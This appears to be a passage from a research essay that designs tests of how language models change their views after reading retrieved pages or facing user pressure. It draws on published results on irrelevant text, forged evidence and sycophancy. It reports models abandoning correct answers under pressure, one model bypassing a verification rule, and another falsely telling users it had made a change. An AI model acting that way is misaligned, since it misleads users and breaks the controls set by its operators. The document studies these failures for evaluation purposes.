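A fuller test would use one factual question and one contested question on the same subject, so the same pages can serve both. Suppose an invented town, Norbridge, has lowered its speed limit from 30 to 20 miles per hour. The factual question is whether serious road injuries in Norbridge then fell, and the contested one is whether towns should make this change. Because Norbridge doesn't exist, the answer to the factual question can't be in the model's training data, and the researchers don't have to write false pages about a real place.

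The main evidence is a hospital report with injury counts from before and after the change. The researchers keep the wording of the questions fixed and vary only what else the model receives.

| What the model receives | Desired result, factual question | Desired result, contested question |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Baseline answer | Baseline answer |
| Irrelevant text of equal length | Same as baseline | Same as baseline |
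| The hospital report | Large move towards the evidence | Moves only as far as the injury figures justify, with the same stated values |
| Reports from the hospital, the police and an insurer, each with its own records | Larger move than for one report | May move further, because the facts are more certain |
| Three paraphrases of the hospital report | Same as for one report | Same as for one report |
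| A page that asserts an answer without evidence | Small move, depending on the source's reliability | Little or no move |
| The same assertion from the user | No larger than for an equally reliable page | Little or no move |
| The hospital report, then a notice withdrawing it | Return to baseline | Return to baseline |

Bayes' rule gives target numbers for the factual question. Suppose the model starts at a probability of 0.5 that injuries fell, and each report is three times as likely to appear if they did. One report should raise the probability to 0.75, and three independent reports should raise it to 0.96. Three paraphrases of one report should raise it only to 0.75, and withdrawing that report should return it to 0.5. A model that reaches 0.96 after the paraphrases has counted one source three times. The researchers should also run each condition with reports that injuries rose, in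 case the model accepts good news about speed limits more readily than bad news.

For the contested question, researchers should also ask the model how many hours of delay are worth accepting to prevent one serious injury, because that value judgment underlies its answer. The hospital report may change the model's recommendation but should not change this number. The policy chosen for the model determines whether an essay arguing for a higher number should change it. Researchers need to state that policy before they run the test, or they could count any result as a success.

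Tests that use forged evidence need similar care. In *The Facade of Truth (2026)*, GPT-5 recognised 96.0% of misinformation items as false on its own, but 63.6% after it read one round of fabricated evidence. If a forged hospital report looks exactly like a real one and the model has no way to check it, the model should change its view as much as it would for the real one. To test whether a model can detect forgeries, researchers have to include something it could notice, such as totals that don't add up or a conflicting record it could find by searching.

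### Irrelevant text and the noise floor

The irrelevant-text condition measures how much an answer changes when the added text has no bearing on the question. This amount is the noise floor for the other conditions. D'Avenia and Basile (2025) show how high it can be in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*. They used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that scores people from −10 (left) to 10 (right) on economics, with a second score for social attitudes. They inserted the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article about an everyday object, a musical genre or a recent American president before each statement. They combined ten phrasings of the question with four prompts that pressed the model to take a side, which gave 40 scores per paragraph.

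The paragraph about tables moved the economic score 1.19 points to the right compared with no added text. Paragraphs about bottles, cups and plates moved it 0.91 to 1.07 points to the right. Those about sinks and chairs also moved it to the right, by 0.68 and 0.55 points, but these shifts were not statistically significant. For comparison, the test's publishers placed Donald Trump and Joe Biden about one point apart on this axis in 2020.

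The paragraphs about presidents mostly had larger effects, ranging from a 5.25-point shift to the right for Trump to a 1.58-point shift to the left for Barack Obama. But the model sometimes imitated the person it had just read about, so these shifts may not reflect persuasion. It occasionally spoke as an object too. One reply began "As a sink (or basin, for our UK friends)".

Setting the floor takes more than one irrelevant text. Across the twelve paragraphs about objects and music, economic shifts ranged from 0.16 points to the left (reggae) to 1.19 to the right. The shift from the paragraph about Bill Clinton, 0.07 to the left, is within that range, so that paragraph had no clear effect of its own. The shift from the Biden paragraph, 1.30 to the left, is outside it.

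The choice of control also changes the measured size of an effect. The six object paragraphs moved the score 0.90 points to the right on average. Measured against them, the Biden paragraph moved it 2.2 points to the left rather than 1.3.

These figures come from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its developer had modified to stop it from refusing requests. Paragraphs about objects had little effect on a Mistral model of similar size. Researchers therefore have to measure the noise floor separately for each model, and preferably for each question.

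### Separating discrimination from readiness to change

Once researchers know the noise floor, they can count the changes that exceed it. A change is a hit if the new text warranted it and a false alarm if it didn't. The simplest summary is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is zero both for a model that always changes its answer and for one that never does.

Equal differences can hide unequal performance, however, because rates have less room to differ near 0% or 100%. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, deals with this by using

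d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A hit rate of 55% with a false-alarm rate of 45% gives a d′ of 0.25. Rates of 98% and 88% are also ten points apart but give a d′ of 0.88. A second number, c, measures how readily the model changes its answer in general. It is minus the average of the two z values, so it is negative for a model that changes its answer easily and positive for one that does not.

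The adoption rates that Shapira and colleagues reported for two Claude models show why a test needs both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Here, a hit means following a credible source, and a false alarm means following the user's unsupported suggestion.

| Model | Followed credible source | Followed user | Difference | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 21% | 6 points | 0.19 | 0.71 |
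| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98% | 78% | 20 points | 1.28 | −1.41 |

Sonnet changes its answer much more readily, but it also distinguishes better between the two kinds of source. It followed nearly all of the credible source's suggestions, including the wrong ones, so distinguishing better between sources doesn't mean it is better at telling truth from falsehood.

*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi et al., 2026) measured how well models tell right claims from wrong ones, although the claims came from users rather than web pages. Simulated users pushed seven models to abandon correct answers and to correct wrong ones. Llama 3.3 70B gave in at least 96% of the time in both cases, so a test that measured only whether it accepts corrections would have rated it almost perfect. GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro discriminated best, with d′ between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models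 scored below 0.9.

When the user cited a textbook that the model couldn't consult, five of the seven models were more likely to give in than when the user simply disagreed, and four were worse at telling whether the user was right. The user cited real books when right and invented ones when wrong, so a model that recognised the real titles had an advantage.

The researchers also told three of the models to change an answer only if a fresh check or verifiable evidence supported the change. When users claimed authority, the rate at which Llama gave in fell from 97% to 11% if they were wrong, but also from 99% to 38% if they were right. GPT-6 Luna became more reluctant to change its answers under every kind of pressure, and its d′ did not improve.

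Models may change wrong answers more readily than correct ones. When the user only asked for a second look, the models changed 0% to 21% of their correct answers and 3% to 40% of their wrong ones. A model can therefore have a positive d′ even when the user gives it no reason to change its answer. The Norbridge test reduces this problem because every condition starts from the same question and baseline answer.

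Small samples also make d′ unreliable when rates are near 0% or 100%, because z is infinite at those two values. The usual correction adds half a case to the number of changes and one to the number of trials. Even with this correction, going from 49 to 50 changes in 50 trials moves d′ by 0.44.

### Whether changes are predictable in advance

These measures require someone to decide which changes are warranted, and people may disagree about that on contested questions. The martingale test avoids this decision by relying on the principle that rational beliefs should not, on average, move in a direction the believer could have predicted. If a model could predict that further reading would make it more favourable to lower speed limits, it should already be more favourable to them.

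He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measurement. They recorded the probability b that a model gave to a statement before some further reasoning, and the change Δb afterwards. They then fitted the line

Δb = β₀ + M · b.

For a rational reasoner, M should be zero. A positive M means that the model tends to move further towards the side it already favours, which the researchers call entrenchment. A negative M means that high probabilities tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, which is a sign of over-reaction to new information. If M is 0.1, the average change in probability is 0.05 higher for a model that starts at 0.8 than for one that starts at 0.3.

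When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.103 on value-laden questions from a Reddit debating forum and 0.037 on forecasting questions. But He and colleagues studied how models' beliefs changed through their own reasoning, and left the search for outside evidence to future work.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite when new data did arrive. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, they had five models choose batches of experiments and read the results, and all five over-reacted. Experimental data differ from web pages, so neither study settles what retrieval does, but together they suggest that a model could be entrenched when it reasons alone and still over-react to what it reads.

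Akke and colleagues also found an error in the usual calculation. If a judge misreads a model's belief as too high, the next reading will probably be lower, which looks like over-reaction. For a perfectly rational agent, the measured score is then

−σ² / (Var(b) + σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the reading errors and Var(b) is the variance of the true beliefs. If the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors 0.1, the score is −0.01 / 0.05, or −0.2, even though nothing is wrong with the agent. The correction uses the belief measured one step earlier, so it needs at least three readings. In a simulation with a rational agent, it changed the score from −0.035 to 0.002. Independent errors of this kind push the score down, so they can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found.

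A related test follows the whole path of a belief. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, show that a rational person's beliefs should, on average, move only as much as their uncertainty falls. For a yes-or-no question, movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). Suppose an agent's belief goes from 0.5 to 0.8, back to 0.5, and to 0.8 again as it reads three pages. The movement is 0.27, but uncertainty has fallen by only 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. One such path could occur by chance, but an agent whose beliefs often move like this is giving each new page too much weight.

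Session length matters for such tests. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), models given random yes-or-no outcomes mostly satisfied the martingale property over short sequences but departed from it over longer ones. Researchers who test only the first few pages an agent reads could miss a problem that appears later in the session.

The martingale test can't replace the paired test, because a model that never changes its views also passes it. The martingale test also assumes that evidence arrives as the model has reason to expect. If researchers secretly supply only favourable pages, they can predict which way even a rational model's views will shift. The pages should therefore be a fair sample of what a search would return.

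### Frozen collections and the live web

To test how an agent searches as well as how it weighs pages, researchers can give it a frozen collection of documents and change one document between conditions. *DRNoise* does this with 1,650 true records and 100 false summaries written for its tasks, alongside a large shared background collection. The change may affect which documents rank highly, what the agent searches for next, when it stops and what it finally judges, so researchers need to record every step to tell these effects apart.

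A frozen collection can't show how often a real search engine would return the page. But live search results change between runs, so a tester making a before-and-after comparison on the live web could mistake a change in the results for a change in how the model weighs evidence.

One compromise is to record a live search session and replay it with a single page altered. The live runs show which pages agents find, and the replays show how changing one page affects the answer. A replay fails if the altered page leads the agent to run a search that isn't in the recording, so researchers would need a saved collection of pages to handle new queries.

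### Repeated runs and unreliable judges

Researchers need about 190 runs in each condition to measure a shift in an evenly split answer to within 10 percentage points. It is usually better to spread these runs over many questions, because runs about speed limits only measure the model's behaviour on speed limits. Answers to the same question also tend to be similar, so counting each run as independent evidence overstates the precision. Basta and colleagues avoided this by resampling whole questions when they calculated margins of error.

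Some aspects of free-text answers are harder to label than others. In the study by Basta and colleagues, human coders agreed closely on whether a model had conceded (0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed much less on how the model explained its change of answer (0.47), partly because some models had misunderstood the question about it.

Botas and colleagues checked whether their judges were internally consistent, which requires no answer key. The judges scored the same reply for a claim and for its opposite. The two probabilities should sum to 1, and their sum was off by only 0.03 on average. The judges also should give a narrower claim no more support than a broader claim it implies. When averaged over replies, their scores met this condition in all 20 sets of claims.

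The researchers had two judges from different companies score each reply, and dropped the reply if the scores differed by more than 0.2. The judges agreed within that limit on 88.5% of replies. Dropping the others makes the remaining scores more reliable, but a test of retrieval would have to use this rule cautiously. Retrieved pages that disagree may lead a model to hedge, and judges are likely to disagree most about hedged replies, so dropping those replies could remove the effect under study.

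Researchers should also check that a judge can tell a summary from an endorsement. They could write replies that describe the Norbridge report accurately and then reject its conclusion, and see whether the judge scores them as agreement.

### Actions and persistence

A test of an agent should record what it does as well as what it says. In the Norbridge case, the agent could divide a road-safety budget between lower limits and other measures. The researchers would compare its choices with its stated view in every condition, including the baseline.

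Basta and colleagues also tested their seven models as customer-support agents that could change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Five models never broke this rule, though each was tested in 960 conversations without valid verification. One of the five was Llama 3.3 70B, which had given up almost every correct answer under pressure. Ministral 3B broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, and the user had claimed authority in 45 of those 58. Ministral 8B told 20% of verified users that it had changed the address when it hadn't. Researchers should therefore check the agent's tool calls, since its account of them may be false.

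Measures that protect stated beliefs may affect actions differently. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), two interventions against misinformation moved models' stated beliefs in opposite directions but their actions in the same direction. With one of them, a warning given in advance, Llama 3.1 8B acted on a false claim in 13 of 20 trials, down from 18. A test that measured only beliefs would have missed that both interventions moved actions in the same direction.

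To test persistence, researchers can repeat the questions immediately, after unrelated work, and in a new session with the agent's memory switched on. A warranted change should last as long as the agent can still access the evidence, and the effect of a withdrawn report should not return. It could return if the memory software saved "injuries fell in Norbridge" but not the withdrawal.

### What existing tests cover

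Existing tests cover most parts of the paired design separately.

| Test | What it varies | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Triedman and Shmatikov | Number and balance of arguments on contested issues | Irrelevant text, copies, actions |
| Naphade | Distinct web pages and paraphrases of one page | Claims from users, later corrections, actions |
| *DRNoise* | One false page in a searchable collection | Contested questions, copies, claims from users |
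| Shapira and colleagues | Source of a claim and whether it is correct | Pages with arguments, searching |
| Basta and colleagues | Whether the user is right, and the kind of pressure | Retrieved pages, contested questions |
| Botas and colleagues | Strength of the user's apparent belief | New evidence, which the researchers screened out |
| Hussain and Nielbo | Whether other models are right | Retrieved pages, contested questions |
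| D'Avenia and Basile | Irrelevant and political paragraphs | Evidence for or against the statements |

None of these tests checks whether a model reverses a change after its source withdraws the evidence. The tests also use different models and questions, so their scores can't be combined into a profile of any one model. Cisneros-Velarde's study is one of the few that use an irrelevant-text control with contested questions. It replaced relevant arguments with arguments from other questions.

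Developers could run the full set themselves and publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. One Anthropic system card lists sections on political even-handedness, bias in question answering, election integrity and malicious use of agents. None of these section titles mentions changes in the model's views after it reads web pages, though one of the sections could include such a test.
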